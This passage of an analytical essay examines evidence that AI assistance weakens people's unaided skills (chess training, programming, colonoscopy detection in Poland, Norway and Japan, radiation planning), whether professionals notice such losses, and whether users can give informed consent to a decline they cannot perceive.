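Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but a study of more than 200 chess students covered a 12-week training programme. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani worked on both this study and the Turkish experiment, and their co-author describes the chess study in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Every student got AI tips at key moments, and some, chosen at random, could also press a button for help whenever they liked.

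Students with the button played better during training, although the others eventually caught up. When tested without AI, students with the button had improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Help harmed learning most on problems that were difficult but within a student's reach, and little on problems that were trivial or far too hard. Stronger players were harmed no less than beginners. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, partly because help made winning less satisfying, so practising less may explain some of the gap. Both groups had AI, so the study cannot show how either group compares with students who train without AI.

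The students with the button knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. This is different from not noticing a loss, and a warning would not have told them anything new. But they could know they asked for too much help without knowing how well they would play on their own, and the account does not mention anyone asking them to predict that.

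Evidence from real customer-service work is more encouraging. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents who had an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Shen and Tamkin report that the assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved by 15% on average, and that less skilled workers gained most. Outages provided an unplanned test of how agents performed without the assistant, and inexperienced agents who had worked with it kept their gains. This evidence doesn't show whether the agents knew they had improved.

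Not all workers keep what they gain. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. The study compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". The results may differ because a support agent can understand a suggested reply and use the same approach with the next customer, whereas a consultant who can't read code learns little from code the AI writes.

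### Who does the effortful step

In most of these studies, people learned more when they did the difficult part of the task themselves than when AI did it. The best evidence comes from the Turkish classes and the chess programme, because researchers decided which tool people got. The guided tutor made pupils work out the solution, while the open chatbot often gave it to them. Among the programmers and the people doing fractions, the pattern could partly reflect differences between those who chose to ask for explanations or hints and those who didn't.

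Effort helps people learn only when it goes into the step the later test requires. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz. Two people who had the AI write their code got the highest scores of all because they then asked it questions until they understood the code.

This also helps explain why the result for cover letters was different. Readers can see most of what makes a letter good, especially just after a lesson on the principles, but they can't see from the answer to a maths problem how anyone reached it. Lira and colleagues make the same point, and warn that their result may not apply to maths or programming. People can therefore learn from work that AI does for them if they can see from the result how to do it themselves.

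Knowing that a test is coming may help too, although the evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who offloaded part of a task did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people had to offload but knew the test was coming. However, the Turkish pupils knew that an exam would follow and count towards their grades, but many still asked the chatbot for the answer.

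An employer or teacher can't tell from the finished work whether the person or the AI did the difficult part. Yao (2026) makes this point about competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 users of a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. One programmer may use AI to practise more effectively and another to avoid practising, yet both can submit the same solutions. The patterns Yao found are consistent with the difference showing up in supervised contests that ban AI, because the qualifying rounds select for skill that people have acquired.

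Doing the difficult part also helps people learn what they can do themselves. The programmers without AI kept running into errors, and each error showed them something they had not understood. But people who skip the difficult part do not always overrate themselves. The chess students knew they were relying on help too much, and the cover-letter writers did not notice how much they had improved.

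### Which studies asked about unaided skill?

Only two of the nine main studies here asked people to rate their unaided performance or their skill. Neither reports how many marks people expected to get without AI, so neither shows how far they overestimated or underestimated themselves. Three others asked about learning or understanding, which is related, but people can feel sure of it more easily than of a test score.

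| Study | Rated own unaided performance or skill? | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Yes, on a five-point scale after the exam | Open-chatbot users saw no clear loss, and guided-tutor users thought they had done better |
| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | Yes, along with how much they had learned | They did not notice that they had improved more than people who practised alone |
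| Shen and Tamkin, programming library | No, only how much they had learned | AI users thought they had learned less, after taking the quiz |
| Oertel and colleagues, understanding code | No, only how well they understood the code | 36% thought they understood their own code better |
| Melumad and Yun, learning about a topic | No, only learning and ownership | AI users thought they had learned less |
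| Kosmyna and colleagues, essays | No, only ownership and satisfaction | ChatGPT users felt the least ownership |
| INSEAD Knowledge, chess | No, only reliance on AI | They knew they relied on it too much |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | None reported | Unknown |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service | None reported | Unknown |

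## Do experienced professionals lose skills to AI, and could they tell?

Most people in the learning experiments had little skill to lose. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Clinics keep records of how often doctors find these growths, so researchers can compare the same doctors' unaided results before and after they used AI.

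The two most directly relevant studies reached different results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a large fall in unaided detection in Poland. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in Norway. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both.

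| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Design | Looked back at existing records | Planned in advance, in three phases |
| A detection means | At least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer | At least one growth of 5 mm or more, judged by eye |
| Second unaided measurement | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
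| Unaided procedures by experienced doctors | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Their detection rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio (1 means no change) | 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12 |

### The fall in Poland

At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in about the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

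A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and this let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

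The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the patients probably also differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover.

The results with AI switched on give some support to this doubt. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier, even though an earlier trial found that the system raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the system could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the change in patients explains part of the six-point drop, the loss of skill was smaller than six points.

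The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary spell follows an unusually good one without any change in skill.

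Critics have also objected that the study's other measures did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). If the doctors were missing more adenomas, the additional ones they missed were probably less dangerous.

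### No clear fall in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed each doctor before AI, with AI, and after the clinics had removed it. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was removed was no better or worse than their rate before AI.

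The researchers had planned the trial to detect a five-point rise, not a fall. Even so, with over 1,000 procedures in each phase, it had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one among the experienced doctors, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. The interval around the result is compatible with a final rate of 23% to 31% for the experienced doctors. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap, so if the two measures are comparable, a real fall of two to five points would fit both studies.

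But the measures may not be comparable. The Norwegian doctors recorded only growths of 5 mm or more, so the trial could not have detected a decline in finding smaller ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which most of the extra adenomas found with AI were small. If doctors who rely on AI stop looking as carefully for small growths, the Polish measure would show a drop in unaided detection that the Norwegian one would mostly miss.

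The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the tool. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors in the trial found its alert sound disturbing. People who pay little attention to an AI system keep practising the skill themselves, so they are less likely to lose it.

### A lost skill or a lapse of attention?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any ill effect had time to wear off.

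An effect that wears off by itself seems more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that the doctors could be paying less attention, as a driver might in a car with self-driving features.

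The short timescale supports this explanation. Three months is little time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, and the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. The baseball umpires in Cho's study also got worse after working with a machine, but neither study tested whether people could recover their old performance by trying harder.

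### Japan and other specialties

A third colonoscopy study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived got better at finding them unaided, and the other doctors' unaided detection did not change significantly. Fifty-three doctors took part, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

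This is reassuring, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

Other specialties have even less evidence. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for a review of AI in diagnosis, and relies only on the Polish study for evidence of lost unaided skill. The review calls the finding a "signal", meaning that it needs confirmation. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. Even for colonoscopy, the effect of training with AI on later unaided performance is the priority for future research, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combined five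 randomised trials.

### Could one doctor have noticed?

Suppose the Polish fall was real and every doctor's unaided detection rate dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. If one of them checked her own records, how many colonoscopies would she need to tell the drop from bad luck?

The usual standard is a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of procedures she needs in each period is approximately

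*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is her old detection rate and *p*₂ is her new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. With *p*₁ = 0.284 and *p*₂ = 0.224, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, which is about 820. A slightly more exact version gives 825.

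So she would need about 825 colonoscopies from before the system arrived and another 825 unaided ones from afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 42 in the three months before and 34 in the three months after. At that pace, she would need about five years for the first set and six more for the second.

With only 42 and 34 procedures, she could learn almost nothing from her records. She would expect to find adenomas in about 12 of the first 42 patients and 8 of the next 34, compared with 10 of those 34 if she had lost no skill. The loss therefore amounts to two patients in three months, and she would not know that she had missed their adenomas.

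Many of her colleagues' rates would also be misleading because of chance. More than a quarter of doctors who had lost no skill would still see their rate fall by six points or more, and more than a quarter of those who had lost six points would see their rate stay level or rise. Four doctors' rates rose in the Polish study, but those four may still have lost skill.

Bhuta said that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small sample. Even in a larger sample, chance could explain why one experienced doctor in Norway had a detection rate of 36.1% in 216 patients before AI and 28.5% in 260 patients after it.

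Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to monitor their own detection rates with and without AI to catch changes early. The arithmetic suggests that a doctor who tracks only their own rate would notice a fall late, if at all. A group of doctors can combine their records, but even the whole Polish study had only about a three in four chance of detecting a six-point fall. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who work at one of the study's four centres, said they had expected a small effect at most.

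The calculation covers only what a doctor could learn by counting detections. She might also sense that her attention was drifting, or a colleague might point out a growth she had missed. Nobody knows whether this happened in Poland or Norway, because the researchers used procedure records and a national registry, which do not include what the doctors thought of their own skill.

### Professionals who said that they noticed

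Some professionals report losing skills. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 doctors, medical physicists, treatment planners and hospital administrators involved in radiation treatment for cancer at a North American hospital system. The clinicians had begun using an AI system that proposes a radiation dose plan for them to review and adjust. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

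After a few months, some staff became uneasy. One senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. A dosimetrist, who designs the treatment plans, noticed she was skipping some of her usual adjustments. She used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

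These staff may have had clearer signs of skill loss than the endoscopists. A dosimetrist who plans a case by hand can notice that it takes longer than it used to, but an endoscopist who misses a growth finishes the procedure as usual. People may therefore be more likely to notice a loss when it makes their work slower or harder than when it only causes mistakes that nobody sees.

The study gives little evidence that the staff were right. At a workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to plan a case without AI, and the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. The researchers call this an informal exercise and do not report timed results from before the system arrived. People used to a fast tool may also feel slow without it even if their own speed has not changed.

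The interviews and workshops may have made people more aware of losing skills. In one discussion, participants described near-misses that they had never before connected with a loss of skill. Without such discussions, they might not have noticed the loss.

### Worry about skill loss

Far more professionals worry about losing skills than describe a particular loss. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports the American survey that Scientific American cited, in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were worried. Ipsos polled 355 clinicians in mid-March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). Wolters Kluwer sells an AI product that supports clinical decisions, as Healthcare Dive notes.

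In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 74% were worried about deskilling. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% held both views. Someone can consistently worry about the profession and trust their own judgement, but checking an AI answer without a reference takes the same unaided knowledge that these respondents fear clinicians will lose.

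Professionals can also worry about skill loss before any is possible. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as cameras passed into the airways. Of these, 73% were concerned about procedural deskilling and 83% that trainees would fail to develop expert skills. AI was still rare in this field in most of the countries, so these answers must mostly be predictions, perhaps influenced by the Polish study. The researchers say that they measured perceptions, not performance.

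EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes a survey in which 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills through AI. A mildly apprehensive doctor may well believe that she has lost no skills so far.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people whose jobs involve handling information. People who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. The workers described how much thought they had put into particular tasks, so the survey does not support Futurism's headline, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025). A manager who barely thinks about an email that AI drafted may be able to write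 one as well as ever.

Following people over time does not solve this problem if researchers infer skill from confidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned people in three waves and concluded that their skills were eroding. Its evidence includes growing use, with the share who considered AI normal for regular work rising from 19.0% to 65.2%, and people's limited confidence in solving complex problems alone or checking the AI's answers. But people may use a tool more because it has improved, and low confidence in a hard task may be accurate.

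None of these surveys compares what people believe about their unaided skill with how that skill has changed.

### The missing study

To find out whether professionals notice a skill loss caused by AI, a study would need repeated unaided tests, a measure of what people believe about the change, and a comparison group that works without AI. No study described here has all three. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which Rani and colleagues tested people's ability to judge claims over several weeks. Accuracy on new claims, measured just after people used AI, declined. Because the study had no comparison group that never used AI, the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused the decline or people had simply become tired of the task.

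For endoscopists, the study could work as follows. Researchers recruit experienced doctors at clinics that have not yet bought an AI system and choose at random which clinics get it first. Before it arrives, every doctor watches a set of colonoscopy videos without AI and marks any growths. They do the same with new videos of equal difficulty after six months, a year and two years. Before each later test, the researchers ask them:

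- What score do you expect today?
- What score do you think you got the first time?
- How much has your unaided skill changed since then, in points?

The doctors do not learn their scores until the study ends, because the scores would reveal the change they are supposed to notice on their own.

Suppose the average test score of doctors with AI falls from 84 to 76, while that of doctors without it falls from 84 to 82. AI then accounts for about six of the eight points the first group lost, and something else, such as age or boredom with the test, accounts for the other two. If the doctors with AI believe they lost one point, they have missed seven of the eight. If they correctly say eight, they have noticed the decline, but they still could not know that AI caused about six of those points.

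Videos would also require far fewer cases than clinic records. Most patients have no adenoma that a doctor will find, so their records reveal little about her skill, but researchers can choose videos that nearly all contain one. If a doctor spots 80% of the growths in such videos, a loss in the same proportion as the Polish one would lower her rate to about 63%. By the same calculation as before, detecting this drop would take about 110 growths in each test, instead of 825 patients. Videos would not test how well she moves the camera to expose the folds of the bowel, so a full study would also need clinic records.

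Researchers could distinguish lost skill from lapses of attention by paying some of the doctors for accuracy, then testing everyone again after two weeks of work without AI. Doctors who recover as soon as they are paid were probably being less attentive. Those who recover only after practice probably lost some skill and regained it.

The tests themselves could change the result. An unaided test every six months gives doctors extra practice, and those who struggle with it get a warning that most doctors never get. The researchers could deal with this by testing some doctors only at the start and the end.

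Finding people to work without AI may be harder. METR struggled to recruit programmers for its second trial because some refused to give up their AI tools. It may still be possible in colonoscopy. Zhou's hospital tried an AI system for three months, found no significant improvement in detection and did not keep it.

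## Can someone give informed consent to a loss they cannot perceive?

The accountants whose software handled their tax work did not know what they were forgetting. If someone had asked them halfway through whether they were happy to keep using it, they would probably have said yes while overestimating what they could still do without it. Whether that would have been informed consent depends on what informed consent requires, and most of the thinking about that comes from medicine.

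### What informed consent requires

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements that writers on medical consent mostly agree on. The patient must be competent to decide, be told the relevant facts, understand them, act voluntarily, and consent.

Faden and Beauchamp think this list owes too much to malpractice law, which concentrates on what doctors say. A doctor who needs an operation may already know all about it, and can then give informed consent without any disclosure. They define informed consent as an *autonomous authorisation*. A patient gives it when she understands the proposal well enough, is largely free of other people's control, and intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. By authorising, she takes on some responsibility for what follows, unlike a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders.

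They contrast this with consent that only satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute, for example, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

The UK Supreme Court considered how much a doctor must disclose in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor had a policy of not mentioning this risk, and did not tell her about it, because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section.

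The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material depends not only on its probability but also on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are. Doctors must explain the risks in a way the patient can understand, but a patient may choose not to hear them.

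The judgment covers medical treatment and creates no duty for software companies. But the idea of a material risk also helps identify which facts matter to someone's choice outside medicine.

### Consenting to an AI assistant

Suppose a freelance translator starts drafting her translations with an AI assistant. Nobody requires her to use it, so her choice is voluntary.

She is also competent. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a person's competence can vary between tasks and change over time. A translator who has lost much of her skill can still decide how to run her working life. But she may become worse at judging the assistant's drafts, and she needs that judgement to know how much the assistant is helping her.

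Disclosure is harder, because nobody knows much about the risk. None of the AI studies described so far tested translators, and the two main colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors' unaided detection fell. An honest warning might be that some professionals did worse without AI after working with it, that others did not, and that she might not notice if her own unaided work got worse.

She could understand every word of that warning and still misjudge the size of the risk. Connolly and colleagues found that people know skills fade but tend to underestimate how much. Understanding is often poor in medicine too. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% of whom wrongly believed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer. Another 40% were unsure.

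Authorisation fits this case worst. A patient authorises a surgeon to cut her open, but the translator's skill fades because she stops practising, not because she has authorised anyone to take it away.

### Consent at the start and consent later

Suppose researchers established that 20 of every 100 translators who use the assistant lose more than ten points on a 100-point test of unaided skill within two years. The translator would accept a loss of up to ten points in return for faster work, but would stop using the assistant if she lost more. She decides that a one-in-five chance of the larger loss is worth taking. Her decision is at least as well informed as many medical decisions, so a statistical warning can support *initial consent*.

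After two years she is still using the assistant. To decide whether to carry on, she needs to know whether she is one of the 20. The warning described translators in general, so unless she has worked without the assistant in the meantime, she knows no more about her own case than she did at the start. If 100 translators reasoned as she did, all 100 would carry on, including the 20 who would stop if they knew how much they had lost. *Continuing consent* therefore requires information that no warning at the outset could have contained.

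Medical ethics treats consent as ongoing. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, says that a patient can withdraw consent at any time, and that a change in circumstances can invalidate it unless someone tells her about the change and obtains her approval. But theories of consent concentrate on the moment when a person agrees. *Consent as a compositional act*, which concerns the use of personal data in research, says that existing models hardly mention revoking consent. The right to withdraw is also of little use to someone who cannot find out that she has a reason to use it.

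### The argument that consent lapses

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, describe reliance on AI as an exchange in which people hand over some of their autonomy without disclosure, without much awareness of it and without deliberate consent. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data. The case against continuing consent can be made more exact in four steps:

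1. To go on consenting to something, a person needs access to any changes that are material to her decision.
2. A large fall in her unaided skill is a material change.
3. Relying on the tool removes the evidence that would show her the fall.
4. So her consent lapses unless something outside her measures her unaided skill.

Step 1 is too strong if "access" means that she must know about every material change. Millum and Bromwich show why with two imaginary drug trials. In the first, the researcher knows of two risks, discloses both, and adds that there may be others nobody knows about. In the second, she also knows of a third risk but doesn't disclose it. The participant has exactly the same information in both trials, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent is invalid in the second trial because the researcher controls his decision by withholding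 something relevant, and that ignorance alone does not invalidate consent.

By this reasoning, the translator still consents if nobody knows that her skill has declined. It would be different if the company's records showed that she had begun accepting even bad drafts unchanged and the company did not tell her.

A more plausible version of step 1 requires only a fair opportunity to find out about the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a similar idea, that what often matters is whether someone had the chance to make a good choice, not whether she made one. The translator has a fair opportunity if she knows that her skill might fade and can easily test it, but the radiologist whose hospital never turns off its AI system doesn't have one.

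Step 2 is true of some skills and some people. The translator may need her skill to catch the assistant's mistakes, or to work for clients who forbid AI. If she plans to retire next year, she may reasonably not care about losing it. The *Montgomery* test allows for such differences, because it covers what matters to the particular person as well as what would matter to a reasonable one. Some abilities matter to almost everyone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe understanding, planning and self-regulation as the competence people need to form their own judgements and act on them.

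Step 3 is exaggerated, because reliance on AI often weakens the evidence of a loss but does not always remove it. A dosimetrist may notice that she has become slower at planning by hand, whereas an endoscopist could work for years before seeing a loss in her own records. The translator knows that she has stopped practising and could infer that her skill has faded, though she would probably underestimate how much.

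The conclusion in step 4 also needs correcting, because the translator can measure her own skill. She could translate a few pages without the assistant and have them compared with her old work by a colleague who doesn't know which is which. Only the impression she forms of her skill while working with the assistant is unreliable.

It is also unclear when her consent would lapse. One translator might have lost no skill and another 30 points, without either having tested herself. If not knowing is enough to end consent, both have stopped consenting, even though the first is right about her own skill. If consent ends only after an actual loss, only the second has stopped consenting, and neither can tell whether she is the one who has.

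*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) distinguishes two functions of informed consent. Consent gives permission for something that would otherwise be wrong, and it helps people choose what suits their values. The translator's permission may remain valid, in which case the company does not wrong her by renewing her subscription. But as her idea of her own skill becomes outdated, her willingness to continue becomes weaker evidence that the arrangement still suits her. This happens gradually, so there need not be a particular day on which her consent lapses.

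### Silent side effects

Patients often consent to harms they cannot feel. Methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, can damage the liver and bone marrow before the patient feels ill, but few people would say this prevents her from consenting to the treatment. By the same reasoning, people may be able to consent to a loss of skill they cannot perceive.

Patients can consent to taking methotrexate, even though they may not feel the damage it does, partly because they have regular blood tests to detect it. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people can consent to a harm they can't perceive if someone checks for it.

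But such consent cannot always require checking. Doctors don't test for every silent side effect, and people who join drug trials accept risks that nobody has discovered yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such ignorance is compatible with informed consent if it exists only because the research is at an early stage. The case for testing is strongest when the harm is likely, serious, and detectable early enough to do something about it. A large fall in a doctor's ability to find precancerous growths could meet those conditions, while a slight loss of elegance in business letters probably would not.

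AI companies can no longer treat skill loss as an undiscovered risk, because researchers have published evidence of it, though they still disagree about its size. A company that knows of this evidence and says nothing is closer to the researcher who hides the third risk than to the one who has never heard of it.

### How much does she need to understand?

Perhaps consent needs much less understanding than the four-step argument assumes. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always better. They see consent as a way to waive particular rights and obligations, which doesn't require knowing everything that might follow. *Advance research directives* also describes treating the validity of consent as separate from how much the person understands.

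Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require even less understanding. A person has to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, but she does not have to understand the risks. One of their examples is Ezra, who has never had sex and agrees to have it with his partner. He cannot know what it will be like, and it disappoints him. His consent is still valid because he understood what she was proposing. If that is enough, a translator who knows that AI will write her drafts can consent without knowing how much skill she will lose.

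This is a good answer to the claim that the company has violated the translator's rights. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as consent that succeeds in waiving a right, and they do not claim that it makes a choice wise or suited to a person's values. The translator may have validly consented and still be doing something she would stop if she knew more.

Millum and Bromwich also expect more of the person requesting consent. In their 2021 paper, they argue that the requester must disclose a fact if the requester knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. They give the example of a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back. Up to a third of patients get a headache afterwards, so a doctor who doesn't mention this misleads the patient.

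The third condition is awkward to apply to AI. Few people now expect a software company to warn them about losing skills, so the company may owe them no warning. But they may not expect one because companies have never given one, and it would be odd if staying silent excused a company from having to warn people.

### Losses that can be undone

How careful consent must be depends on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that riskier and more consequential procedures require stricter consent, while nurses take blood with hardly any consent process. If a lost skill comes back with a few weeks of practice, the translator can recover from a mistaken choice, so she needs to know less before she starts.

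Some evidence supports this. The accountants were clearly recovering within about two years of losing their software. Margondai and colleagues also accept that people usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this for memory in the nineteenth century.

Little research has examined whether skills recover after people have relied on AI. The Norwegian endoscopists' skill may have recovered after their clinics removed the system, or it may never have declined. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish short-term adjustments to AI from lasting changes, and that long-term evidence is lacking.

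Margondai and colleagues point out that people may need a skill before they have time to relearn it. For example, a pilot whose flight computer fails has no time to retrain before landing.

People also have to discover a loss before they can reverse it. The accountants began relearning only after clients and the tax office questioned their figures. A skill that would take six weeks to recover can stay lost for ten years if the person doesn't know it is gone.

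### Nobody signs a form to buy a calculator

Consent matters because it permits one person to do something to another that would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon who operates without it commits battery. The translator does nothing to anyone else when she opens an app, and the company does not touch her. There seems to be no right for her to waive, so it makes no sense to ask whether she waived it properly. People have been giving up mental arithmetic for decades, and nobody thinks shops needed their informed consent to sell them calculators.

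Faden and Beauchamp would probably agree with this objection. They consider whether informed consent should cover everyday acts such as authorising an appliance repair, and answer that the term has historically applied only to medicine and research. The objection succeeds for an adult who chooses her own tools, because informed consent as a formal requirement does not apply to her.

But some of the reasons for requiring informed consent in medicine may still apply to AI. Jacobs explains that medicine sets a higher standard than ordinary commerce partly because doctors know so much more than their patients. AI companies may also know things their users do not, because they can analyse the records of millions of conversations. Margondai and colleagues argue that AI differs from a calculator because companies often design AI products to keep people using them and to adapt to each user's habits.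 This is truer of some products than others, but where it is true, the company has a stronger duty to be honest about the effects of long-term use, even if it does not need users' signed consent.

A consent form might not help the translator much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised medical records, where the main risk is a data leak. Few patients can judge how likely a leak is, so asking for their consent may protect them less than good security and legal rules would. Similarly, the translator would probably learn more about her skill by working for an hour without the assistant than by reading ten pages of warnings.

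She still has the same reason as a patient to want an informed choice, even if nobody is obliged to obtain her consent. The four-step argument therefore works without the word "consent". Its conclusion is then that people may keep doing something they would reject if they knew what it had done to them.

### When the change alters the person judging it

In the cases so far, the translator could make a good decision if she knew her test score. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices for which more information would not be enough. As Jacobs explains, Paul's theory of *transformative experience* concerns experiences that change a person in two ways. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if the person cannot know what it is like until she has had it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about.

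People usually make important choices by imagining each outcome and picking the one that best fits their values. Paul argues that this method fails for a transformative experience, because people can't imagine the outcome beforehand and don't know what they will value afterward. Paul's most vivid example is an offer to become a vampire. You can't imagine what it would be like, and once you are a vampire you may be repelled by things you now love, such as sunbathing. Having a first child is a more ordinary example.

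Losing a skill is usually not transformative in the first way. The translator was once a beginner, so she has a fair idea of what it is like to be unable to translate. A trainee who never acquires a skill has no similar experience of having it. For example, a medical student who decides to let AI read every scan cannot know what it is like to glance at an image and sense immediately that something is wrong, so she cannot fully imagine what she is giving up.

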